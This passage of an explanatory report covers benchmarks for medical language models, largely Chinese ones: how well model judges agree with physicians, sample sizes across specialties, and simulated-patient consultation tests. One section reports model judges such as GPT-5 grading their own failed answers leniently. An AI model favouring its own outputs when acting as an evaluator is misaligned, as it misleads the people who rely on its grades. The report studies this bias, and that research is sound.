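| GPT-5.1 | 0.779 | 0.738 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.782 | 0.771 |
| Qwen3-8B after fine-tuning | 0.844 | 0.808 |

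All three judges agreed with the physicians about as well as the two groups agreed with each other, or better. The fine-tuned judge did best, but its training data came from other models' answers to apparently the same 250 cases. It had probably learned how physicians apply these particular criteria, and might do worse on new criteria.

GPT-5.1 was much stricter than the physicians. It marked 36.9% of the criteria as met, while the two groups of physicians marked 51.0% and 54.3%. On a typical answer, that is the difference between 11 criteria and 15 or 16. The threshold in CACS@10 magnifies this gap, because 11 criteria score 9.5%, 15 score 28.6% and 16 score 33.3%. The threshold came from physicians' grading, so the models had to reach it under a harsher grader than the doctors did. Zheng and colleagues chose GPT-5.1 partly because it would give conservative scores and partly because it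 had not been trained on the benchmark's physician decisions.

Judges can also be too lenient. In LLMEval-Med, GPT-4o and human graders agreed on whether an answer was usable 92.4% of the time overall. Agreement was much lower for longer medical texts, where GPT-4o often accepted answers that people rejected, so Zhang and colleagues used human marks there. They had revised the checklists and the judge's instructions after studying disagreements, so the 92.4% may be too high if it includes the answers they studied. They chose GPT-4o partly because its marks barely changed when it graded the same answer five times, though consistent marks can still be wrong.

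Changing the judge usually affects scores more than rankings. CSEDB's main judge was DeepSeek-R1, whose kappa with physicians was 0.42. When Wang and colleagues replaced it with GPT-4.1 or Kimi K2, the six models stayed in the same order, and with GLM-4.6 the order was nearly the same. This is only limited reassurance, because the models' scores were far apart to begin with. The judges' scores differed by about 0.23 to 0.25 on a 0-to-1 scale. Wang and colleagues call these differences small, although MedGPT's lead over the second-best model was only about 0.15. The differences were probably calculated case by case, and if so, some would cancel out in the totals.

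### Judges that favour their own answers

DeepSeek-R1 was both a judge and one of the models being tested in CSEDB, as GPT-4o was in LLMEval-Med. This matters because models tend to overlook faults in their own answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested 12 models as both writers and judges. It first used criteria that a computer program can check, such as whether code passes a test, to rule out differences of opinion. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failed code as failed code from unrelated models. Overall, 97% of its verdicts were correct, but its mistakes were heavily in its own favour.

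When grading its own answers on HealthBench, GPT-5 added between 4 and 5 points out of 100 to its score, and the small model Gemma 3 4B added nearly 11. The two Llama models did not clearly favor their own answers. Pombal and colleagues had no physicians' verdicts for these answers, so they used the majority vote of five models as the standard. The figures therefore measure bias relative to other models. The bias was stronger for negative criteria, which describe faults, and for criteria about communication and emergency referrals.

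In ClinConsensus, GPT-5.1 graded GPT-5.2 and ranked it first. The two models are closely related, but it's uncertain how far a model's bias toward its own answers extends to those of related models. GPT-5 graded GPT-oss-120B, another OpenAI model, slightly more harshly than it graded models in general. If GPT-5.1 favoured GPT-5.2 by 4 points of rubric accuracy, this could raise GPT-5.2's CACS@10 by as much as 5.7 points, more than its 5.1-point lead over Baichuan-M3.

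GPT-5.2 also came first under the fine-tuned Qwen judge, so favouritism probably doesn't explain its position, though it may have widened its lead. Under that judge, Alibaba's own Qwen3.5 Plus replaced Claude Opus 4.6 in the top three. Either judge might be favouring models from its own family. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among judges from five model families reduced this bias but did not remove it. Ranking the models by the physicians' own grades on the 250 shared cases would be a better check, since neither group of physicians has a model family to favour.

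## Does a result in one specialty carry over to another?

A good result in one specialty is only weak evidence of how well a model will do in another. In some tests, the same model scores highest in nearly every specialty, but its score in one can be half its score in another. In other tests, the top model also differs by specialty. Most benchmarks also have so few cases per specialty that chance alone can produce large differences in scores.

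### What covering a specialty involves

A benchmark can list paediatrics among its specialties with only a few questions about children, but a paediatrician would need broader coverage before relying on the score. The test should cover the main tasks of the job, such as diagnosis, dosing and advice to parents, and patients from newborns to teenagers. It should also cover illnesses treated in township clinics as well as those treated in children's hospitals.

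CSEDB, the weighted benchmark that Medlinker helped to design, allows some comparison between specialties. Wang and colleagues broke its results down by 26 departments and 11 patient groups, including newborns, pregnant women and people with chronic kidney disease. No model came first in all of them. In mid-2025, DeepSeek-R1's safety scores were low in obstetrics and psychiatry but competitive in thyroid and breast surgery, while OpenAI's o3 scored poorly on effectiveness in infectious diseases.

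The 2,069 questions are spread over 26 departments, an average of about 80 each. Each department's questions cover up to 30 metrics, which leaves fewer than three per metric. A psychiatric hospital that wanted to know how well a model catches lethal drug interactions in its own patients would have two or three questions to rely on, if any.

Whether a result carries over also depends on the source of the cases. *CP-Env* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) simulates a hospital with patients drawn from cases in leading medical journals. Journals tend to publish unusual cases, so a high score there is weak evidence of how well a model would handle the coughs and rashes common in an ordinary clinic.

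### MedBench v4

The fourth version of MedBench, described in *MedBench v4* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, November 2025), has the broadest coverage on paper, with over 700,000 tasks in 24 primary specialties, divided into 91 secondary ones. Clinicians from more than 500 hospitals, medical societies and academic centres reviewed the items, and the largest share of these institutions is in East China. The benchmark has separate tracks for language models, models that also take images, and agents.

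The platform draws a new test set about every three months, sampling across tasks and specialties so that small datasets still appear. Developers can either connect a model to the platform or download the questions and upload the model's answers.

Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judges the open-ended answers on a scale from 0 to 5. Ding and colleagues checked it against a panel of 1,000 licensed medical professionals, who graded about a fifth of the items. They report high agreement, with a kappa above 0.82 "on key tasks", but don't identify those tasks. They describe the panel as covering surgery, internal medicine, emergency medicine and TCM, so the figure is weak evidence that the judge can grade psychiatric advice.

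The platform also tests fewer specialties than its full collection covers. Ding and colleagues describe the active pool, from which the platform draws its tests, as 36 datasets covering 43 specialties. If they counted these the same way as the 91 secondary specialties, the pool is missing more than half of the 91. The first *MedBench* platform, in 2024, also covered 43 specialties. It had 300,901 questions but used only 8,913 in a test round, or about 207 per specialty if they were evenly spread. The collection has since more than doubled, but the number of specialties in use appears unchanged.

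The main difficulty for a hospital department is that the published results are broken down by capability rather than by specialty. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall score among the language models, at 62.5 out of 100, followed by Grok 4 at 60.9 and o4-mini at 56.8. Claude led in answering medical questions, writing medical text and complex reasoning, while Grok 4 was relatively stronger in understanding medical language. An overall score of 62.5 could come from 62.5 in every specialty, or from 80 in cardiology and 45 in psychiatry.

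The successor, *MedBench v5* (2026), reports agents' results by task. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 75.2 on recognising what a user wants, and Qwen3.7-Max-Preview scored 92.0. That difference might matter to a developer, but a children's hospital can't use it to predict how either model would respond to a worried parent.

Ding and colleagues acknowledge that the data in MedBench v4 come mainly from large tertiary hospitals and academic centres. Primary care doctors, who handle most of China's patient visits, have fewer tests and drugs available. A cardiology score from MedBench v4 therefore mostly measures performance in hospital cardiology, which is different from helping a village doctor decide whether a patient's chest pain warrants a two-hour drive.

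### Differences between specialties

In ClinConsensus, Zheng and colleagues merged 36 specialties into eight groups and reported results for each. The average CACS@10 across the 11 models ranged from 27.2% in the best group to 21.3% in the worst. The leading model, GPT-5.2, ranged from 35.4% down to 28.4%, and scored lowest in neurology and psychiatry.

A low score in one specialty may reflect how hard its cases were. Zheng and colleagues labelled 32% of all cases as highly difficult, but by their figures about 173 of the 254 neurology and psychiatry cases, or 68%, had this label. The models averaged 28.5% on easy cases, 24.8% on medium ones and 18.0% on hard ones. At those rates, a group with 68% hard cases would average between 20.2% and 21.4% even if the specialty made no difference, and the lowest group average was 21.3%. Difficulty could therefore account for nearly all of a low score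 in neurology and psychiatry, although the labellers may have found these cases hard because of the specialty.

The way Zheng and colleagues chose cases may also have hidden some differences between specialties. They dropped cases on which three earlier models scored above 50%. A specialty that models handle well would have lost more cases than one they handle badly, making the two look more alike.

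*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* shows a larger contrast. On its written clinical scenarios, which covered 12 departments, nine of the ten models did worst in obstetrics and gynaecology, where they scored between 0.124 and 0.262. The exception was Baichuan-M4, which scored 0.533 there and did worst in neurology, at 0.483. A hospital that avoided using any model in obstetrics because nine of them did badly would have missed the one that did much better. All ten models scored at least 0.975 on the benchmark's guideline questions, which covered 15 specialties, so a knowledge test would not have revealed the problem.

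Scores in *MedRealMM* were particularly low in psychiatry. Every model scored 40 or less, including Claude Opus 4.7, which was otherwise consistent, and so did the doctors' original replies. The doctors' low score suggests that the cases or rubrics were unusually demanding. The benchmark includes only consultations in which a patient's image could affect the answer. In psychiatry these images are presumably photographs of prescriptions or test reports, so the benchmark omits conversations that depend entirely on what the patient says.

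The best evidence that a model's lead in one specialty can carry over to others comes from outside China. *PhysicianBench* (2026) tests agents on tasks in electronic health records, and GPT-5.5 came first in seven of its eight specialty groups. In the eighth, nephrology and urology, it scored 29.2%, behind the best Claude result of 33.3%. A hospital choosing a single model for every department could reasonably pick GPT-5.5 on this evidence. However, it scored close to 60% in endocrinology, about twice its score in nephrology and urology, so a kidney clinic that relied on a trial in the endocrine clinic would expect far too much of it.

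### How many cases a specialty needs

Small samples make all these comparisons less certain. If a model passes a share *p* of *n* cases, the usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

ClinConsensus has 2,500 cases in 36 specialties, or about 69 each if every case counted once. For a pass rate of 30%, which is only an illustration, the margin at 69 cases is 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7/69), or almost 11 percentage points. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 41%. The same calculation for other sample sizes gives:

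| Sample | Cases | Margin around 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Average specialty in ClinConsensus | 69 | ±10.8 points |
| Average department in MedRealMM | 88 | ±9.6 points |
| Smallest of the eight ClinConsensus groups | 226 | ±6.0 points |
| Largest of the eight groups | 472 | ±4.1 points |
| All of ClinConsensus | 2,500 | ±1.8 points |

The problem gets worse when someone picks out the best and worst specialties from a long list. Suppose a model had a true pass rate of 30% in all 36 specialties, with 69 cases in each. Its highest and lowest results would still typically differ by about 23 percentage points by chance alone.

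Zheng and colleagues merged the specialties to avoid such small samples. With eight groups of about 312 cases each, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 7 points in pass rate. The observed gap of 5.9 points is smaller but probably isn't due to chance alone, because it is based on partial credit averaged over 11 models, which varies less from case to case than a single pass or fail. But merging put neurology and psychiatry in one group, so a psychiatrist can't tell from a low score whether the models did poorly on depression or on strokes.

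Some published categories are much smaller. The evidence-traceable benchmark has six items on autoimmune diseases, where the average score was 0.023. If each item were pass or fail, a model that failed all six could still have a true pass rate as high as 39%. The benchmark's 365 laboratory cases cover 53 conditions, about seven each, and its developers treat results at that level as descriptive only. In 2023, *Benchmarking Large Language Models on CMExam* compared only departments with more than 50 questions. That minimum is sensible but still leaves a margin of error of about 13 points.

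Reducing the margin of error to 5 points would require about 323 cases per specialty, or roughly 11,600 for all 36. ClinConsensus cost around 1.6 million yuan to build, or 640 yuan a case. At that rate, the larger benchmark would cost about 7.4 million yuan, half of what Fudan University's Eye and ENT Hospital agreed to pay for a single model. A national programme could therefore afford it, though finding enough physicians to write the cases might be harder.

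### Comparing models on the same cases

Fewer cases are enough when the question is which of two models is better in a specialty and both have answered the same cases. The cases that both pass or both fail say nothing about which is better, so only the ones where they differ matter. If model A alone passes *b* cases and model B alone passes *c*, the margin for the difference between their pass rates is

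margin = 1.96 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

Suppose models A and B both pass the same 14 of 69 cases, A alone passes another 9, and B alone passes 1. A's pass rate is 33.3% and B's is 21.7%, a difference of 11.6 percentage points. If the models had answered separate sets of 69 cases, the margin of error on that difference would be 14.8 points, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Because they answered the same cases, the margin of error is 8.6 points, so A is probably better.

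Testing two models on the same cases gives a more precise comparison between them if they tend to fail on the same cases. If their successes are unrelated, this pairing helps little. Pairing also can't show whether a model is better at cardiology than at psychiatry, because the two specialties have different cases. It doesn't make the estimate of either model's own pass rate more precise either.

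Wang and colleagues used a paired comparison to test whether more structured instructions improved DeepSeek-R1's answers in CSEDB. Sixty shared cases were enough to detect an improvement in both safety and effectiveness. However, that is only about two cases for each of the 26 departments, so the result supports using such instructions in general but cannot show that they help in any particular department.

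### Studies of a single specialty

A study of one specialty can put all its questions where a broad benchmark has only a few dozen. Long, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Evaluation in Traditional Chinese Medicine for Stroke*, wrote 203 questions on how TCM understands and treats stroke. They drew on classical texts, question banks, published cases and a guideline on cerebral haemorrhage, and had senior TCM physicians agree on the answers. They tested GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 in June and July 2025:

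| Type of question | Number | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 46 | 83% | 76% |
| Multiple choice | 137 | 70.1% | 52.6% |
| Essay on a classical text | 10 | 73.5% | 90.5% |
| Essay on a clinical case | 10 | 53.5% | 79.5% |

DeepSeek-R1's lead in the multiple-choice section is too large to be easily explained by chance, but its lead in the short answers comes from just three questions. GPT-4o did better on the essays. Its largest lead was on clinical cases, where the models had to give a diagnosis, a treatment principle and a prescription with reasons. A TCM hospital that chose DeepSeek-R1 based on the multiple-choice result would have picked the weaker model for the task closest to its work.

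The essay result comes from only 20 questions, though the marking was fairly consistent. Two experts marked each answer out of 10, and their marks differed by at most one point 88% of the time.

Long and colleagues attribute DeepSeek-R1's lead to its training on Chinese text, and GPT-4o's to stronger reasoning and writing. The first explanation is plausible, but the essays were also in Chinese, and half of them were about classical Chinese texts, where such training should have helped most. The study does not separate the effect of training data from other differences between the models. Long and colleagues also say their conclusions need checking in other areas of TCM, such as gynaecology and paediatrics. That caution is well founded, because the ranking did not carry over even from one type of question to another within a single disease.

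Other recent studies are narrower still. In paediatric orthopaedics, *Comparing Chinese-language large language models for caregiver questions about developmental dysplasia* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 on 53 questions about a hip disorder in young children, 31 that carers often ask and 22 from guidelines. *Comprehensive evaluation of large language models for pediatric pectus excavatum education* (October 2026) compared five newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, on information for families about a sunken breastbone.

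Several studies have tested models in ophthalmology. *Comparative performance of large language models for patient-initiated ophthalmology consultations* used 31 common patient questions and collected one answer from each of five models on 6 March 2025. *Benchmarking large language models for congenital cataract parent counseling* (March 2026) tested ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and three other models on advice to parents. *DeepSeek-R1 outperforms Gemini 2.0 Pro, OpenAI o1, and o3-mini* (2025) used complex reasoning questions in Chinese and English. A model that reasons well about a difficult eye disease may still explain a cataract operation badly to a parent, so even within ophthalmology these three studies cannot be combined into one score.

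Oncology and psychiatry are harder to judge from this kind of work. The review by Zong and colleagues includes specialty examinations in radiation oncology, critical care and ultrasound, but passing a radiation oncology exam doesn't show that a model can manage a patient with cancer.

### Why the studies cannot simply be added up

Such studies don't combine well into one large benchmark. The hip, eye and stroke studies have 287 questions in total, but 203 of these (71%) are about stroke in TCM, so a simple average over all the questions would be no use as an estimate for medicine in general. Giving each study equal weight would fix that problem, but the scores would still be on different scales, because some are percentages of correct choices and others are experts' ratings of essays.

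The models also differ between studies. The hip study appeared in September 2026 and the breastbone study in October, and both cover advice for the families of children with skeletal problems, but they have no model version in common. If their scores differed, a reader could not tell whether the condition or more than a year of model development caused the difference. The breastbone study also used the models through their ordinary apps and web pages, as a parent would, and scores obtained through a developer's interface might be different.

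Language can matter as much as specialty. *Generative Artificial Intelligence-driven orthodontic education practices* cites a test covering 16 dental subfields in which DeepSeek-R1 scored 76.06% in Chinese and 60.04% in English. GPT-4o scored highest in English, at 73.98%. Someone comparing an English-language dental study with a Chinese-language eye study might therefore mistake the effect of language for a difference between specialties.

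Counting wins avoids the problem of different scales but not the others. *Applications of DeepSeek in Medicine* (June 2026) found 283 head-to-head comparisons between DeepSeek and other models. DeepSeek did better in 126 and worse in 73, and the other 84 had no clear winner. A win over an outdated model counts as much here as a win over a current one. Only 24 of the 353 studies in the review met high methodological standards, and 235 were of low quality.

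Researchers could make single-specialty tests more comparable by running the same models on all of them within the same few weeks, with the same instructions and access. Long and colleagues have put their stroke questions on the code-sharing site GitHub, so others could include them. Such a comparison would show whether the model that scores highest in one specialty also does so in others. Comparing the scores themselves would still require questions of similar difficulty in each specialty, and physicians from different specialties would first have to agree on what counts as similar.

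## What happens when the model has to conduct the consultation?

Most models make far more mistakes when they have to ask for the facts of a case than when they get them all at once. *MedRoundsQA* (Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on the same cases in both forms. Every model scored lower in the consultation, by 13 to 39 percentage points.

One of their cases, a patient with heart failure, shows how this happens. An examination question based on the case would list rapid weight gain, swelling and breathlessness when lying flat, and most medical students could name the disease. In the consultation, a simulated patient with little education talked about eating too much salt. The model asked general questions and settled on a digestive complaint. A better-educated simulated patient with the same case file began with the weight gain and swelling, which led the model to ask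 about breathlessness at night and reach the right diagnosis.

The written version already contains the decisive facts, as does the examination question about the herdsman with brucellosis. In a consultation, a doctor has to suspect heart failure before having any reason to ask how many pillows the patient sleeps on.

### How a consultation test works

The tester begins with a case file that the model under test cannot see. A program breaks the file into short facts, such as a headache that has lasted two weeks and gets worse in bright light. Another language model plays the patient. It opens with the main complaint, then uses the list of facts to answer questions. In some tests, another program holds the examination and laboratory results and releases them only if the model under test orders them.

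The model asks questions until it decides it has enough information or reaches a limit, usually 12 to 20 turns. Deciding when to stop is part of the test. MedRoundsQA allowed up to 20 turns, but most models stopped early in more than two thirds of their consultations.

Testers score a model's questions and its conclusion separately, because either can be good without the other. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) reports that a Qwen3 model still scored between 0.58 and 0.69 when it received only the opening information about each patient and could not ask questions, compared with 0.86 to 0.91 when it had the whole case. A correct conclusion is therefore weak evidence that a model asked good questions.

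Long, Bao and Wei (2026), in *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough*, measure the questioning by how much of the case it uncovers:

information coverage rate = relevant facts the model uncovered / all relevant facts in the case

If the heart failure file contains 20 relevant facts and the model uncovers eight, the rate is 0.4. This is a rough measure, because a good doctor may need only a few of those facts. Long and colleagues acknowledge that different sets of facts can justify the same diagnosis, and that experts may disagree about which facts are necessary.

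### Which questions the model must ask

A rubric can give more weight to the questions that matter most. *MedDialogRubrics* (Gong, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this kind built at Ant Group, with 5,200 invented patients and more than 60,000 criteria. Gu Jinjie, who leads Ant's LingSante project, is a co-author, but the published results cover only other companies' models.

Ant used no patient records, which avoids the privacy problem. For each disease, its programs collected the main symptoms, warning signs, risk factors and similar diseases from medical encyclopaedias, textbooks and guidelines. They then wrote each patient in stages, starting with an outline of the illness, then adding age, habits and medical history, the details of each symptom, and finally the opening complaint. Automatic checks caught cases that lacked a necessary symptom or had a contradictory timeline.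 The set of cases is large and consistent, but because the patients are built from textbook descriptions, they probably match those descriptions more closely than real patients do.

To write the criteria, one model drafted several lists of questions that a competent doctor would ask, using a database of medical guidelines. Another model scored the lists, and a further check made sure that they covered the warning signs. Lists that failed went back for revision. Three experts then voted on each criterion, and Ant kept it only if at least two of them approved. The score for a case is

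case score = sum of the weights of the criteria met / sum of the weights of all criteria

Suppose the heart failure case has four weighted criteria: asking about breathlessness when lying flat (5), swelling (3), weight gain (3) and diet (1). A model that asks only about breathlessness scores 5/12, or 0.42, which is higher than the 4/12, or 0.33, it would score by asking only about swelling and diet.

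Gong and colleagues tested four models in the role of doctor. Each model had up to 12 turns and could ask another question or end the history by writing "End Inquiry". The instructions also listed which aspects of the history the test would mark, so the scores may be higher than in ordinary use.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, reaching about 52% after nine or ten turns. GPT-5 was below 30% at the fourth turn but overtook DeepSeek-R1 by the ninth and kept improving. DeepSeek-R1 levelled off near 40%, and Qwen3-235B at around 30% to 35%. All four are 2025 models that now have successors.

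Gong and colleagues conclude that even the best model missed nearly half of the important points. But they label their chart as question precision, which would be the share of a model's questions that matched an important point. A model could score well on that measure by asking three excellent questions and missing every other important point. The chart also places GPT-5's best result at 13 turns or more, which is beyond the stated limit. The ranking of the models is probably sound, but the claim about missing half the points is less certain.

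Gong and colleagues don't report how often the models reached the right diagnosis, so we can't tell from the results how much the missed questions mattered. The marking is also uncertain. A majority vote of three model judges matched the experts with an F1 of 75% to 79%, and two of those judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were among the models tested.

### The same models with and without the full case

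EviMed, a benchmark by Long and colleagues at Fudan University, includes a single-turn version for comparison, which MedDialogRubrics lacks. The team took 200 cases from each of five sources, including collections of skin disease and rare disease cases and real hospital records. Ten models diagnosed every case twice, first from the complete file and then with up to 16 turns to question a simulated patient and order tests.

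The table gives the percentage of correct diagnoses for four of the models on two of the sources:

| Model | Hospital records, full case | Hospital records, consultation | Rare diseases, full case | Rare diseases, consultation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64.0 | 47.0 | 75.0 | 37.0 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 63.0 | 51.0 | 61.5 | 24.5 |
| GLM-4.6 | 60.5 | 45.0 | 59.0 | 21.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.5 | 43.5 | 32.0 | 10.5 |

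The drop averaged about 20 percentage points across all ten models and five sources. Rare diseases were especially hard, presumably because a model is unlikely to ask about the signs of a disease that isn't among its candidate diagnoses.

The ranking of the models also changed. GPT-5-mini had the highest score on the complete hospital records, at 67.5%, but scored only 46.5% in the consultations, below DeepSeek-v3.2. Meditron3-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B with extra medical training, scored 42.5% on the complete records, compared with 37.0% for the original Llama. In the consultations, Meditron scored 20.0% and Llama 34.5%, and Meditron uncovered 23.4% of the relevant facts, compared with Llama's 40.5%.

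Long and colleagues then divided the work between two models. One asked the questions, and the other made a diagnosis, checked whether the facts supported it, and had the first ask more questions if they did not. When the small Qwen2.5-7B asked and GPT-5-mini diagnosed, the average success rate was 58.2%. With the roles reversed, it was 27.1%. GPT-5-mini got 51.5% when it did both jobs under the same setup, so Qwen2.5-7B was the better questioner. This is good evidence that taking a history and reasoning about it are separate abilities in these models.

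The same experiment shows that the drop depends partly on how a developer sets up the model. In an ordinary consultation, without the checking step, GPT-5-mini averaged only about 41%. The comparison was also slightly unequal, because only the full-case instructions told the model to reason before answering. When Long and colleagues added a similar instruction to the consultations, GPT-5-mini's success rate rose by 3 to 8.5 points, depending on the source.

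The cases in MedRoundsQA are in English, but several of the models are Chinese, including two specialised ones. These are their percentages of correct diagnoses on 1,387 cases from examinations and a medical journal:

| Model | Full case | Consultation |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 72.0 | 41.9 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 66.1 | 27.1 |
| HuatuoGPT | 60.6 | 35.9 |
| Baichuan-M2 | 48.0 | 19.9 |

M2's result is disappointing because Baichuan had trained it on conversations with simulated patients. That training may not have carried over to English cases, or to a simulated patient that followed different rules.

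Doctors might also do worse in a consultation than when working from a full case file, but few tests check this. Mohamed and colleagues had three resident physicians question the simulated patient in 60 difficult cases. The physicians diagnosed 48% correctly in about seven turns, while five models averaged 27% and took 12 turns. The physicians' lead shows that the cases were not impossible. But the physicians did not diagnose the cases from the full files, so their drop in accuracy can't be compared with the models'.

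Asking more questions would fix only some of the failures. Mohamed and colleagues examined 943 failed consultations. In 30% of them, the model never asked the decisive questions. In 40%, it hedged or recommended general tests even when it had enough information to commit to a diagnosis. Accuracy also levelled off after 6 to 12 turns, as most models kept asking relevant but not very informative questions.

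*MedKGEval* (2025) reports a similar pattern in Chinese. Scores for diagnosis and history taking tended to fall as conversations got longer, and smaller and specialised models often answered too soon. Difficult cases probably take more turns, though, so conversation length may not have caused the lower scores.

Some models score higher when they conduct the consultation. In *KlinikeBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 12.9 points higher in conversation than on the single-turn version of the same 333 tasks, and GPT-5.4-mini scored 8.7 points higher. DeepSeek-v4-pro fell from 63.9% to 29.4%, and the smaller DeepSeek-v4-flash fell from 64.2% to 18.0%. The two DeepSeek models' nearly equal single-turn scores did not predict the 11.4-point gap between them in conversation. The single-turn version gave models only the patient's intake information, while the conversation also let them use tools, so GPT-5.4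 may have improved because it had access to more information.

Newer models still fail most of these tasks under the benchmark's strict pass rule, which covers more than the diagnosis. Claude Opus 5 passed 34% to 40% of the time and GPT-6 Astra passed 28% to 36%, depending on how many steps they were allowed to take. Extra steps helped a little, but not consistently.

### Missing, contradictory and late evidence

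Comparing the two forms shows how much worse a model does in a consultation, but not where it goes wrong. *MedBench v5* (June 2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, tries to locate the errors by altering the information in three ways. Omission removes important evidence, such as a laboratory result. Contradiction adds a false statement, such as a claim that a patient with negative hepatitis markers has tested positive for hepatitis B. Delay holds back test results until a later turn.

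The laboratory's researchers took five cases from each of 18 datasets, for a total of 90. Each case has eight versions: one unchanged, three with a single kind of damage, three with two kinds, and one with all three. The researchers prepared the user's messages in advance for all 720 resulting scenarios. A model can ask for a missing result, but its question doesn't change the user's next message, so the test measures how the model handles information more than how well it interviews.

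A model judge then audits five steps:

| Step | What the judge looks for |
|---|---|
| Information gap detection | The model notices that important information is missing |
| Follow-up strategy | Its questions are relevant and not repetitive |
| Contradiction detection | It notices statements that conflict |
| Diagnosis update | It changes its mind when new evidence justifies this |
| Evidence grounding | Its conclusion rests on facts from the case |

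Most steps have more than one measure. For the first step, the main one is

gap detection ratio = important gaps the model noticed / all important gaps in the case

If the heart failure case lacks an ECG, a chest X-ray and a blood test, and the model notices that two of them are missing, the ratio is 0.67. The diagnosis update step includes a measure of jumping to conclusions:

premature closure ratio = scenarios in which the model reached a firm conclusion too early / scenarios in which the measure applies

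Some of the most striking results come from the multimodal track, in which cases can include images. The table shows contradiction detection, where higher is better, followed by premature closure, where lower is better:

| Condition | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.00 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 0.40 |
| Delay | 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.30 / 0.27 | 0.83 / 0.07 |
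| Omission and delay | 0.75 / 0.33 | 0.39 / 0.53 | 0.29 / 0.33 |
| All three | 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.94 / 0.07 | 1.00 / 0.00 |

Gemini's contradiction detection fell from 1.00 to 0.30 when evidence arrived late, but this is weak evidence that delay stops a model from noticing conflicts. The delay condition contains no added contradiction, so the low score must come from whatever other inconsistencies the judge counted, and there may have been very few. When the researchers added contradictions, Gemini detected between 93% and 100% of them. On the text track, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.00 for the unchanged cases and 1.00 when a contradiction was the only change, which also suggests that the scores without an added contradiction are based on few examples.

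Claude never closed a case prematurely in the unchanged version, but did so in a third of cases when evidence was both missing and late. The multimodal track has only 15 cases, so a third is five cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 62%. GPT-5.5 closed cases prematurely more often in the unchanged version (40%) than when evidence was delayed (7%), which is hard to explain except by chance or inconsistent marking.

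All three models closed too early less often when a scenario contained a contradiction as well as omission and delay. If every case was counted, they did so in only one of 45 scenarios with the contradiction, compared with 18 of 45 without it. The models seem to become more careful when they meet an obvious conflict, but missing evidence gives them no such cue. On the text track, with 50 cases and partly different models, the rate of premature closure never exceeded 0.06. On the 25-case agent track, it reached 0.28 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.42 for Grok 4.20 when evidence was missing, so the problem is not confined to cases with images.

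The researchers also tracked statements the models made up. Damaging the information had little effect on how often a model first invented something, but it made the model more likely to repeat the invention in later turns and reason from it. A doctor who reads only the final answer might not notice that part of it rests on a detail the model invented in an earlier turn.

All of these results depend on the automatic judge, whose scores agreed only modestly with human ratings (a kappa of 0.32) on 440 ordinary answers from the same benchmark. The paper reports no such check for the five audited steps, which are probably harder to score.

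### Real consultations

*MedRealMM* (July 2026) uses 5,620 real consultations from JD Health's online hospital. All of them include images that patients uploaded, such as photographs of a rash or a laboratory report. JD Health and its partners avoided simulated patients because they think simulation often fails to capture how complex and unpredictable patients are.

But a recorded patient can't answer new questions, so the researchers stopped each consultation at a difficult moment, just before the doctor replied, and had the model write the next reply. To choose the moment, one program looked for a reply that needed real clinical work, and another checked that the images mattered. Physicians accepted the choice in 199 of 200 sampled cases. This method preserves the patient's own words but tests only one decision at a time, so a model that asks a good question gets credit for it without having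 to use the answer.

Each case has between 3 and 19 criteria, with negative weights for harmful or unsupported statements. The score is the sum of the weights of all criteria met, divided by the sum of the positive weights. Negative scores count as zero. For example, if a case has two positive criteria worth 10 and 6, a reply that meets both but also makes a mistake worth −8 scores 8/16, or 0.5.

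The mistakes explain much of the doctors' lead. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 met more of the positive criteria than the doctors' original replies, but also made more of the mistakes. Images raised the leading models' scores by 14 to 20 points.

The doctors' lead was widest in history taking, though part of it may come from how the researchers made the rubrics. Claude Opus 4.7 drafted them with access to the original doctor's reply, and although physicians removed criteria that were too specific to that reply, some probably remained. When a doctor's reply consists of two questions, a rubric based on it is likely to reward those two questions over equally sensible ones. The rubrics also include length limits modelled on the platform's, and its doctors, unlike the models, are used to writing within them.

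The doctors wrote their replies during routine work, with an expected response time of about 20 seconds, so the replies understate what doctors can do. On a sample of 200 cases, physicians with plenty of time and reference books scored 60.1, compared with 50.3 for the original replies and 50.7 for Claude Opus 4.7, the best model.

GPT-5.5 scored 38.5 on the same sample. *MedBench v5* includes a task with the same name and description, on which GPT-5.5 scored 86.2 and Claude Opus 4.7 only 53.2. The cases, judge or instructions must have differed considerably, so neither ranking reliably shows which model handles real patients better.

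Real patients also ask follow-up questions. *ThReadMed-QA* (Munnangi, 2026) collected 2,437 English conversations between patients and verified physicians from Reddit and had five models answer the patients' questions in order. GPT-5 scored 75.2 out of 100 on the first question and about 59 on the third. This may be because later questions are harder, but after one wrong answer, another was also 1.9 to 6.1 times as likely, depending on the model.

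### Are simulated patients too easy?

Simulated patients are more cooperative than most real ones. They answer every question, stick to the facts and stay until the end, while real patients forget things, contradict themselves or hide what embarrasses them. Long and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator may not match the stories real patients tell, and say their results compare models within the simulator but don't measure whether they are ready for clinical use.

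In other ways, simulated patients can be harder to interview. In EviMed, each of the patient's replies can draw on at most two facts, whereas a real person asked about a pain may describe where it is, when it occurs and what someone else thinks is causing it. Real patients also upload test results without being asked. The drop in performance from the full case to the consultation could therefore be larger or smaller with real patients.

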